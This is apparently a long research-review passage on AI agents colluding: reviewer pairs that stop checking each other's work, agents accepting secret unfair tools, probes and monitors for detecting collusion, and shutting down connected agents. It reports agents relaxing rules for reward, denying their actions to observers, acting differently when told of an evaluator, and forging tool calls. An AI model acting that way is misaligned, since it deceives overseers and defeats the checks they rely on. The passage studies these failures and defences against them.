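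In price collusion, each seller depends on the other to keep prices high, but a reviewer earns more by accepting its partner's work than by rejecting it, whatever the partner does. The agents therefore need no threats, trust or agreement to keep accepting each other's work.

The agents still have to learn from feedback that accepting is rewarded. When agents running Qwen3.6-27B rejected work that came without the raw log, they were told 91% of the time that their verdict was wrong. One wrote to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." In the runs that Shi and colleagues made public, 98 of 100 agents on this model wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents accepted in the next episode 64% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. In Luo and colleagues' own runs, the chance that an agent would give in was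 30% after one rejection marked wrong and 83% after three. Once an agent had been rewarded for accepting, it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

The calculation predicts a stronger pull on more competent agents, because their partners are right more often. Luo and colleagues recalculated the ten models' results on a fifth of the original tasks, with ten runs per model:

| Model | Own tasks solved | Episodes in which both accepted | Runs in which this became permanent |
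|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% | 60% |

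The five models that solved the most tasks all colluded in at least 68% of episodes, which fits the prediction. But the other five ranged from 14% to 85%, so something besides the incentive matters a lot. The models are also too similar in ability to test the prediction properly, because even for the weakest, accepting earned more than four times as much as rejecting.

### Why a penalty for bad work has to keep growing

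An obvious remedy is to punish agents for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show why this is hard to get right. Let a right verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, and let accepting faulty work cost a further λ points. Without the log, the average scores are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more when the second is larger than the first. Collecting terms gives (1 − p)(2 + λ) > 2p, which rearranges to

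λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the penalty has to exceed 1.48 / 0.13, or about 11. It has to exceed 36 if the partner is right 95% of the time, and 196 at 99%. As agents improve, a reviewer sees faulty work less often, so the penalty for each case must grow to outweigh the points the reviewer loses by rejecting correct work. A penalty set correctly for this year's agents would be too small for next year's. A firm setting the penalty would also need to know p, which varies from task to task. And in training, a huge penalty that rarely applies makes the scores erratic.

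A firm could instead fine the agent for breaking the rule, whether or not the work was good. If any acceptance without the log loses the agent 10 points, accepting earns 10p − 10, which is less than 10(1 − p) for every p below 1, so the incentive to accept is gone. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this on pairs that had already accepted each other's work twice, using a shorter version of the game in which each agent sent two messages. Both agents in a pair again ran on the same model. When the fine appeared only as a lower score, pairs on GPT-6-Luna kept accepting together in 66% of the next four episodes, pairs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 98%, and pairs on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in all of them. Adding a message that named the violation brought GPT-6-Luna down to 19%, but the other two stayed above 80%.

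Four episodes may be too few to learn from a fine, but the agents also carried on when they had nothing to gain. Cahyono told pairs that rewards had stopped and that the rule still applied. They accepted together in 56% of the following episodes on GPT-6-Luna, 97% on Gemini and 100% on DeepSeek. Pairs that had never received rewards did not start accepting together, and erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every case. The habit seems to begin because of the scoring, and the agents' records of past episodes keep it going.

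### Rewarding the evidence

Luo and colleagues' own remedy is a training method called PROVE, which scores a verdict by the evidence the reviewer had:

| What the reviewer had | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Full log, and the work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, an agent scores 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, so rejecting is always better. This comparison no longer depends on the probability p, so nobody has to adjust the scores as agents improve. Rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a right verdict based on the log earns a point.

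A ten-episode run contains hundreds of steps but only 20 verdicts, so the method also has to work out which steps deserve credit. It scores a message by both agents' verdicts, since a message affects what each can check. It scores a private note by the verdict its writer gives in the next episode, and work on a task by whether the answer was right. It then compares each step with the same step in other runs of the same tasks, so a proper rejection can count in an agent's favour even if the rest of the run went badly. When the researchers left out the score for task work, agents solved 81% of tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 87% under the full method, and collusion was three times as common.

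They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes. During training, the agents saw the same misleading points and feedback as before, and only the scores used to update the model changed. The researchers then tested the model on new tasks. Over ten episodes, the share in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%.

The effect persisted in episodes seven to ten, which the trained model had never reached in training. In those episodes, both agents accepted 2.5% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the untrained model. The effect also persisted when the researchers reworded the rule, or halved or doubled the length of a message.

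Training worked even though it exposed the agents to more pressure. The trained agents rejected more often, so they were told they were wrong more than three times as often as untrained agents. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for untrained agents, and they rarely acted on these notes. Some instead wrote plans for getting the complete log.

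The results were more mixed when the message limit was lifted and the log could be sent. The trained model accepted about 92% of the work whose full log had arrived, as did the untrained one, so it had not simply learned to refuse. But in 33% of its verdicts, down from 47.5%, it still accepted work without an exact copy of the log. In nearly two-thirds of these cases, the log had arrived either complete but in a slightly different format, or at least 90% complete. In the rest, about one in eight of all verdicts, the model accepted work on much less evidence.

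This kind of training relies on an ordinary program, outside the agents' control, to check whether the log arrived. In the Hugging Face incident, agents forged tool calls in their own transcripts, so Luo and colleagues suggest using signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit afterwards. An experiment on computer networks supports keeping this job away from language models. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) gave two OpenAI models 24 files of evidence that each contained a visible defect, such as an outdated reading or a summary presented as raw output. Both models accepted all 24. A simple rule-based checker rejected every one, though Zhang and colleagues had written it specifically for the four kinds of defect in these files. The two models had no partner to please and no history of rewards, so even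 a reviewer with no incentive to skip checks may fail to check properly.

### Conspiracy, adaptation or a bad rule?

The researchers call mutual acceptance collusion. This behavior fits the broad meaning of the word, because accepting work without the log broke a rule, but it fits narrower definitions badly. Agrawal and colleagues define collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party". *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of agents, treats it as coordination in pursuit of a hidden goal and measures the harm to the original goal. The Gemini agents, by contrast, negotiated in a chat that the researchers could read, and most of the work they accepted was correct.

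Even "cooperation" is a doubtful description of pairs that never discussed the rule. Both agents faced the same points and feedback, and may simply have reacted in the same way. The best evidence for this comes from pairing agents with partners that reject work, since an agreement would probably break down once one side stopped keeping it. When Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory, the newcomer rejected everything, but its experienced partner still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that almost always rejected. The untrained agent accepted without the log 69% of the time, only slightly less often than when its partner was also untrained (72.5%).

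The agents also didn't behave like conspirators when they had the chance. Cahyono had an auditor ask colluding GPT-6-Luna agents whether the full log had arrived. Their partner would lose 10 points if they said no, yet none of the 60 answers was a lie. According to Rzeczpospolita, when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents simply for accepting, collusion between Gemini 3.7 Flash agents fell from 72% to zero. The Gemini agents seem to have broken the rule only when they could rationalize it as judging the work correctly.

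The rule was much of the problem, because it required a document that could not be delivered and the scoring then penalized agents for obeying it. When Cahyono planted faulty work and told colluding agents that the full log could now be sent, they read the log, and they accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents could only accept or reject work. If they could also have reported that they were unable to check it, they could have followed the rule and alerted their principals that the process was broken.

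Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule that no agent could follow. That is generous, because the instructions clearly required agents to comply with the rule while maximising their reward. One agent on Qwen3.8-27B got around this requirement by deciding that the instruction was only a guideline.

The adaptation is harder to defend because the agents do not seem to have replaced the log with another useful check. In Luo and colleagues' figures for untrained agents, 174 of 200 pieces of work were correct and 26 were faulty. The reviewers accepted 124 of the correct ones (71%) and 21 of the faulty ones (81%). Work that passed review was therefore correct about 86% of the time, no better than the 87% for all the work. A principal who relied on the reviewers' approval would have been worse off than one who knew that nobody had checked. The numbers are small, but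 they provide no evidence that the agents could tell good work from bad by reading a summary.

A badly designed rule taught each agent a bad habit that continued after the reason for it had gone, so the pairs were not conspiring in any ordinary sense. Human organisations have a similar problem, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes, drawing on research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. People break a safety rule, nothing goes wrong, and the breach gradually comes to seem normal, a process that "does not require villains". In both cases, the danger is that the people relying on the check believe it is still taking place.

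### When the reviewer and the worker come from different makers

Shi and colleagues used pairs of identical models, and the untrained partner in Luo and colleagues' study was a copy of the trained agent's model from before training. We therefore can't tell from their results whether separately built agents would also stop checking. There is some reason to expect that they would, because an agent benefits from accepting its partner's work whoever the partner is.

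Cahyono offers the most direct test, pairing newcomers from one maker with experienced colluders from another while the rewards were still running. In 69 of 90 runs, both agents accepted together at least twice within five episodes. When both agents in a mixed pair started with no memory, this happened in 38 of 90 runs. Those 38 included only 3 of the 30 runs that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini, but 35 of the 60 that included DeepSeek. A difference in makers can therefore slow the habit without preventing it. However, all these agents had the same instructions, rule and scoring, which two unrelated firms would be unlikely to share.

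Agents that act for different principals may never start checking each other's work. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs using Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which each agent had its own principal and private files. No agent in any run went back to a source to test a factual claim that another agent had made, even when the two principals had opposing interests. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless the protocol does the checking. One team wrote the scenarios for every side, so the runs are better evidence about agents with separate principals than about agents with separate makers.

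Agents do sometimes check each other unprompted. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automated checker, and the trick spread. Other agents examined suspicious proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that they did this without human intervention. Two differences from the paired experiments probably encouraged checking. Any agent could read the proofs in full in a shared library, and the agents were competing for a shrinking supply of unsolved problems, so one agent's cheating put the others at a disadvantage.

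In the jar order, the jam maker's purchasing agent might have to read a truck's complete tracking log before approving the haulier's invoice, while the freight agent has to read the factory's unloading record before accepting a claim for broken jars. The jam maker can retrain or instruct only its own agent. Luo and colleagues' test with an untrained partner suggests that this could be enough to protect the jam maker, because the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, even though its partner kept accepting. But the training would not make the freight agent more careful, and the haulier might keep paying for broken jars without reading the record. No one has tested a trained reviewer with a partner from another developer, which might argue for its work more persuasively than a copy of the same model does.

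## Can collusion be detected, and does mixing agents from different makers prevent it?

Many of the agents that stopped checking each other's work discussed doing so in messages that researchers could read. Colluding agents often leave less evidence. Two sales agents can hold their prices at 34 pence without exchanging messages, and two agents that agree on a plan may never carry it out. An investigator therefore has to choose whether to examine what agents do, what they write, or what happens inside their models.

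### Measuring collusion by its cost

*Colosseum* begins with what agents do. It gives a team a shared task with a known best result. If F(x) is the team's total score when its members make the choices x, and x* is the best set of choices, then

regret = F(x*) − F(x)

A coalition of two or more agents counts as colluding if its choices bring the regret to some threshold Δ or beyond.

Suppose the haulier has one truck free on Thursday, with four departure times. The agents of the two glassworks and the jam maker, which has jam to send to a supermarket, must divide the times to maximize the total value to the three firms. No two firms can share a departure. The table shows how much each time is worth to each firm in pounds.

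| Firm | 8 a.m. | 10 a.m. | Noon | 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 100 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Supplier B | 70 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Jam maker | 120 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

The best plan sends the jam at 8 a.m., Supplier A's jars at 10 a.m. and Supplier B's at noon, for a total of £270. Suppose the two sales agents privately agree to favour each other. Supplier A takes 8 a.m., Supplier B takes 10 a.m., and both tell the jam maker's agent that noon is taken, so it settles for 2 p.m. The total falls to £200, so the regret is £70. The glassworks have gained £30 between them, and the jam maker has lost £100.

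Total regret doesn't show who benefited, so *Colosseum* adds a second measure, the coalition advantage. It is calculated from how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, taking the average for agents outside the coalition and subtracting the average for those inside. The jam maker could have earned £20 more by choosing noon instead of 2 p.m., and neither glassworks could have earned more by switching, so the coalition advantage is £20.

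This second measure can fail to show collusion. If the jam maker's agent discovers that noon is free and takes it, the regret is still £50, and the glassworks still have their extra £30. But no agent can now improve its position alone, so the coalition advantage is zero. An auditor needs both figures because the coalition advantage reflects only the lie about noon, not the deal over the early departures.

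Both also require a baseline. Teams of language models often miss the best result through ordinary mistakes, so in practice the baseline is the same team's performance without the suspected link. Rival sellers have no shared objective, so their baseline must be the competitive price, as in the pricing experiments.

### Talk without action, and action without talk

*Colosseum* used these measures on 19 models in teams that divided up work such as software tasks. Most teams consisted of copies of one model. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that they should collude, and compared the results with runs on the same problems that had no private channel. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

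The private channel changed what agents wrote more reliably than what they did. The average collusion score rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers call planning that leads to nothing "collusion on paper". Agents running Kimi K2, an open model, gained little despite explicit instructions to collude. Letting them choose first barely helped, because they passed over better options.

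Evidence is weaker for the reverse, where agents collude in their actions but their messages hardly show it. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, while the collusion score rose by a point or more in only two. But chance alone would raise the advantage in about half of the models. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4.1-mini, whose coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) over 50 paired runs, while its collusion score rose by only 0.13. The researchers picked this model for the longer test because its first result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

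Instructions had a much larger effect than the channel. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion score rose by at least a point, also in 15.

Some of the "collusion" without instructions may have been ordinary teamwork. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates. The channel also let the pair communicate more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. Three people who scored 36 of the conversations agreed well on whether collusion had occurred but less well on whether agents had planned to deceive or manipulate others.

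Reading the private channel was a strong countermeasure. In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 when a second model read their messages and reported any private deals on the team's public board. In a different test, agents believed false claims about another agent's availability in 8 of 40 cases, and in none of 40 once they could see a record that nobody could edit. In the truck example, a live booking sheet would have exposed the lie about noon without anyone reading the glassworks' messages.

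### Would an agent accept a secret advantage?

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool before a four-player game, unlike the last experiment, which gave them a private channel automatically. One tool was a private channel, and the other supplied secret hints on strategy. Agents were told that the tool was unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Neither agent lost anything by refusing.

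Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The exceptions were Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every offer. The table shows the results for the four commercial models, each from a different maker.

| Model | Accepted channel | Channel alliance formed | Accepted hints | Hint alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
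| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude refused to collude, which blocked most of the alliances that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 sought. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a group's safety depends on its composition as well as on each member. But this protection depended on the other models inviting Claude. GPT-4.1 did so in 97% of the hint offers it accepted and DeepSeek-R1 in 95%, while Gemini nearly always invited GPT-4.1. If an agent picked at random among three others, only one of which refused, two-thirds of its alliances would form. If it could ask a different agent after a refusal, it would find a partner on the second attempt. Among the larger open models, Qwen2.5-72B seems to have been the only one that refused, and every alliance the others sought still went ahead.

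Refusal also depended on the wording of the offer. A neutral version still described the tool as private and exclusive but did not call it unfair. Both models that had refused then often accepted, and four newer models showed a similar pattern. In each cell below, the first figure is for the channel and the second is for the hints.

| Model | Accepted when described as unfair | Accepted when described neutrally |
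|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10%, 28% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6%, 68% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

Somebody who wants two agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair, so the figures for neutral descriptions are probably a better guide to how agents would respond to real offers. The two original refusers took harmless tools offered in the same style at most 37% of the time, so they weren't just accepting every tool with a neutral description.

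Testing models for this is difficult because mentioning the test can change how they behave. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the instructions mentioned an outside evaluator, including when they said the evaluator could not see its decision. A firm that told the model about its test would have concluded that the model was safe.

Asking agents afterwards is no more dependable. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the newer models whether they had accepted the tool. When the observer would see only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time, the two OpenAI models sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Denials almost disappeared when the observer could check the record. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials can't all be attempts to hide collusion. In Cahyono's audit of agents that had stopped checking, by contrast, none of the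 60 answers was a lie. Honesty in one setting is evidently a poor guide to honesty in another. A log of which tools each agent accepted removes the need to ask.

Agents that obtained the tools used them effectively. In a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and make a claim about them, which the next player can challenge. Partners used the private channel to show each other their cards and promise not to challenge each other. They challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without tools, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the other players' average fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The players were small open models. Models from different makers were able to work out a deal in plain language, and the colluding pairs included a Mistral model with one from Meta and a Mistral model with one from Alibaba.

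### Looking inside the models

Messages can carry meanings that only the intended reader recognises, so even a complete transcript may look innocent. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish, for example, the activations of honest agents from those of deceptive ones.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended this method from single agents to groups. They scored each agent with a probe and combined the scores. One rule uses the score of the most suspicious agent, and another measures the gap between a suspicious few and the rest. They tested the rules on NARCBench, a benchmark they built in three parts. The first has 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, in which some agents are instructed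 to collude. The second has six quite different kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news. In the third, agents play blackjack and secretly help each other count cards through openly visible signals.

The team trained the probes only on the committees and tested them on the other two parts. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On the blackjack games, the best method for each of four open models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts, after being given examples of collusion from the committees, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

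These scores somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. No single rule did best across all tasks and models, so the near-perfect figures come from whichever rule turned out to work, while someone running a real monitor would have to choose one beforehand. The probes also carried over only partly to environments where agents had started colluding without instructions. Probes are most needed in these environments, since in one of them agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

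Every colluder in the committees also had a secret instruction, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, even if it couldn't tell whether the agent followed it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. All the agents in their main experiment ran on Qwen3-14B. A probe trained the way Rose and colleagues trained theirs separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance. Another published method, which looks for unusual activations, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

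Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers included among its honest examples. At a threshold where 1% of honest discussions triggered a false alarm, it caught 86% of collusion attempts before the committee voted. But this probe also relied mostly on the instruction. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the text and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With two other models, and in a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80.

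When a detector runs also matters. After the vote, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99. Before the vote, when a warning would be useful, the same rule found nothing. Monitors that read the public discussion caught 10% to 25% of attempts at that stage, with 1% false alarms. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had yet argued for the group's option in public, so the monitors had little to detect.

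Activations do seem to contain some trace of the decision itself. In another test, every agent received the same instruction and could follow or refuse it. A probe trained on those choices still separated colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. It caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some models, without any instruction to collude, and probes found those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the most encouraging result for detecting collusion without instructions, but the probes may have picked up some other trace of the extra training.

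A false-alarm rate of 1% is less impressive than it sounds if collusion is rare. Let π be the share of discussions that involve collusion, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

If one discussion in 1,000 involves collusion, and a detector catches 45% of those cases but also flags 1% of the other discussions, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. Catching every case at the same false alarm rate would raise that to only 9%. For routine monitoring, reducing false alarms would help more than catching more cases.

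### Who could run these detectors

The methods differ in the access they require, which matters a great deal once the agents belong to different companies.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regret and coalition advantage | Every agent's choices, and the value of each outcome to each firm | Harm that leaves no gap from the chosen baseline |
| Reading messages | Every channel, including private ones | Tacit collusion and hidden meanings |
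| Checking tool records | Logs of what each agent accepted | Collusion that needs no special tool |
| Probes | The activations of every agent's model | Kinds of collusion unlike the training examples |

All four may be possible inside one organisation. In the jar order, the jam maker sees the messages its own agent receives and the prices both glassworks post, but not what the two sales agents write to anyone else. Neither glassworks has any reason to reveal how much each truck departure is worth to it.

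Activations are even harder to obtain. The probe experiments used open models, which researchers can run on their own machines. A firm that rents a commercial model usually receives only the text, so even the glassworks could not probe their own agents. The model's provider could. Since both sales agents run on the same model, the provider might be able to examine both, but it would first have to know that they were competing for the same customers. If the agents ran on models from two providers, neither provider could apply a group-level test alone.

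Evidence about dealings between companies will therefore mostly come from prices, bookings and messages on shared platforms. A purchasing portal could require users to let it keep records of all of these. The records would cover deals the agents made on the portal, but not those they made elsewhere.

### Does it help to mix makers?

Mixing makers is attractive partly because it requires none of this access. Agents with different training may have different habits, and a flaw in one is less likely to affect the rest. The benefit is easiest to calculate for two agents that review the same work. Suppose each misses a share q of the problems, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same problems. The share that both miss is

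q² + ρq(1 − q)

Two reviewers that each miss 10% of problems together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same problems, they still miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%, so the second reviewer helps half as much as an independent one would.

Models' errors seem far from independent. In the evaluation by Kim and others that Reid and colleagues cite, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The 60% figure can't be used as a value for ρ, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong. But it is a reason not to assume that a second model adds an independent judgment.

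Shared training data is one plausible reason for the overlap, since models that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes. A shared base model would make the overlap larger. A firm that bought its main agent and its reviewer from different software companies might believe it had an independent review when both products used the same model with different instructions.

Making agents completely independent would reduce their shared mistakes, but they could still collude because each gains from it, and changing the maker does not remove that incentive. The experiments on mixed groups fit this view. Mixing makers may have reduced collusion in Lee's markets and Cahyono's pairs, but it did not prevent it. In Liar's Bar, a private channel was enough for models from different makers to make a pact.

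The secret-tool results suggest that differences in agents' willingness to collude matter more than differences in who made them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked alliances by refusing them, and a second copy of it would have refused too. A group of models from four makers has no such protection if they all accept. A refuser helps only if the others need its consent and its refusal holds when the wording changes, which Claude's did not.

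Mixing agents from different makers can hinder legitimate work as well as collusion, because separately built agents misunderstand each other more easily when they have to guess a convention. Mixing also complicates detection, because a probe works on the activations of one particular model. A group from four makers would need four probes with comparable scores, and neither probe study established that this works.

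A firm that wants an independent reviewer can test whether it misses the same errors as the agent it would check, instead of relying on who built it. The jam maker could plant errors in 100 haulage invoices and give the same invoices to its purchasing agent and a candidate reviewer. Suppose each agent misses ten errors. If only one of those errors is the same for both, the reviewer catches nine that the purchasing agent missed and is a real safeguard. If eight are the same, it catches only two, even if a different company built it.

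## What keeps running after one agent in a connected system is stopped?

A firm that finds one of its agents colluding or making mistakes will usually want to switch it off. That stops the agent, but the work it has handed to others continues, and the schedules, files and permissions it has created remain. Decoupling the agent, which means removing it so that nothing else depends on it or responds to it, takes considerably more effort.

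Suppose the jam maker's purchasing agent has started ordering too many jars. On Monday morning, the firm decides to remove the agent and cancel the delivery due on Thursday.

### What outlives the agent

The purchasing agent booked Thursday's truck through the haulier's freight agent, which passed the second leg to another haulier's agent. Neither of those agents stops when the purchasing agent does. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem inside a single company, where a supervising agent shuts down but the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. Their remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor signals its sub-agents to shut down too. The jam maker can build this into its own agents, but it can only send the haulier a request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that cancellation under MCP and A2A is also just a request,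 so a reply accepting it doesn't prove that the work has stopped. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds the problem of retries. If the second haulier's confirmation gets lost, the freight agent may send the booking again.

An agent can also leave ordinary programs running. The purchasing agent might have started a price watcher, which reads both glassworks' web pages and places an order whenever the price drops below 28 pence. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how six widely used frameworks for building agents handle cancellation, using small scripted workflows with no language model. Each framework had at least one configuration in which an action went through after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, usually because the cancellation did not reach a tool running in a separate thread. Time limits were also unreliable. In three frameworks,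 an action could finish after the caller had received a time-out, and a fourth kept the caller waiting past the deadline and carried out the action anyway. Khan tested each framework separately, so the results don't measure what happens between agents from different makers, but firms that use these frameworks start with the same weakness.

Scheduled tasks are easy to miss because they do nothing at first. If the agent set up a repeat order for 6 a.m. every Monday, the firm may think the removal is complete until the following week. A task can also start because the agent has stopped. Lu gives the example of a program that acts when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The jam factory's purchasing agent might have told the freight agent to book the usual truck after two hours without a signal, so that the filling line would stay supplied if the purchasing agent crashed.

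Persistent state, meaning saved instructions, memory, files and settings, also keeps affecting a system after the agent that made it has stopped. A note in the order record for the supplier to add 10% for breakages would inflate the next buyer's orders too. In the Hugging Face incident, later agents adopted methods that earlier ones had left on the message board.

The agent's permissions, including any it has passed on, remain in force until somebody withdraws them. Withdrawing them won't undo some of what the agent has already done. If Supplier A has already loaded the jars, the jam maker can't reverse that by shutting down its own software. It has to arrange a return or pay for the jars, and somebody needs the authority to do so once the agent no longer has it.

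### Work based on what the agent wrote

Other agents may read a faulty output and act on it before anyone notices the fault. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) measured how much this limits the value of stopping the agent responsible. They ran seven-agent workflows across three sites, planted a fault in one agent's output, and raised an alarm shortly afterwards. Some runs used A2A's own controls. Others used Airlock, the team's own system, which records what each agent reads and uses those records to trace where the fault spread.

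| Response to the alarm | Runs with no further faulty actions | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause everything the fault has reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: block only the routes to harmful actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Searching the queue of pending actions would not have helped much either, because across the workflows, agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable when the alarm came. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet begun.

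The agents in these runs were scripts, so the failures did not depend on any particular company's model. In a separate test, language models prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar with a false entry. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the planner and Alibaba's Qwen models were the other agents. Airlock again prevented every wrong lamp command and announcement after the alarm. But a single team ran all the sites and could record everything the agents read, while the jam maker has no such record of what happens inside the haulier.

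### Coordinated shutdown

Coordinated shutdown means stopping an agent and the work it delegated, scheduled or started, then checking that all have stopped. The firm first needs a dependency graph, a map with arrows from each agent, program or record to whatever it starts or supplies. The table lists the arrows from the purchasing agent.

| From the purchasing agent to | Which leads to | What ends it |
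|---|---|---|
| Thursday's booking with the freight agent | The second haulier's agent, then a truck | Cancelling both legs |
| The two-hour instruction to the freight agent | Another truck | Withdrawing the instruction before the agent goes silent |
| The Monday schedule | Supplier A's sales agent, then more jars | Deleting the schedule |
| The price watcher | Either sales agent, then more jars | Ending the program and withdrawing its access |
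| The breakage note in the order record | Larger orders from any later buyer | Correcting the record |
| The access key for the haulier's booking system | Any new booking | Revoking the key |

Lu describes coordinated shutdown for test environments run by a single evaluator. Adapted to the jam maker, the procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the related work from records that the agents cannot edit.
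2. Disable schedules and triggers, including any that respond to the agent's silence.
3. Have a trusted replacement take over anything that must continue.
4. Cancel delegated work and revoke access.
5. Stop the agent and the programs it started.
6. Have an independent verifier check for anything that is still running or could restart.

The only ordering Lu states explicitly is that, before the agent stops, the firm must disable any task triggered by silence and a replacement must take over. The rest of the order follows from how the steps depend on each other. For example, revoking a key can cut off the agent's regular signal, so the firm has to disable the triggers first. Cancelling a booking also requires access, so the jam maker should cancel before revoking the agent's key or use its own separate account.

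The agent can start more work while somebody is compiling the list, so Zhu and Wang begin by preventing the agent from obtaining or passing on any new permissions. Its existing work continues for the moment.

The table compares two ways of carrying out the same actions. In both, briefing the employee who will take over the buying takes three hours.

| Step | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
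| 1 | List the related work | List the related work |
| 2 | Cancel Thursday's truck | Disable the triggers and schedules |
| 3 | Revoke access and stop the agent | Brief the employee, who takes over |
| 4 | Brief the employee, who takes over | Cancel Thursday's truck |
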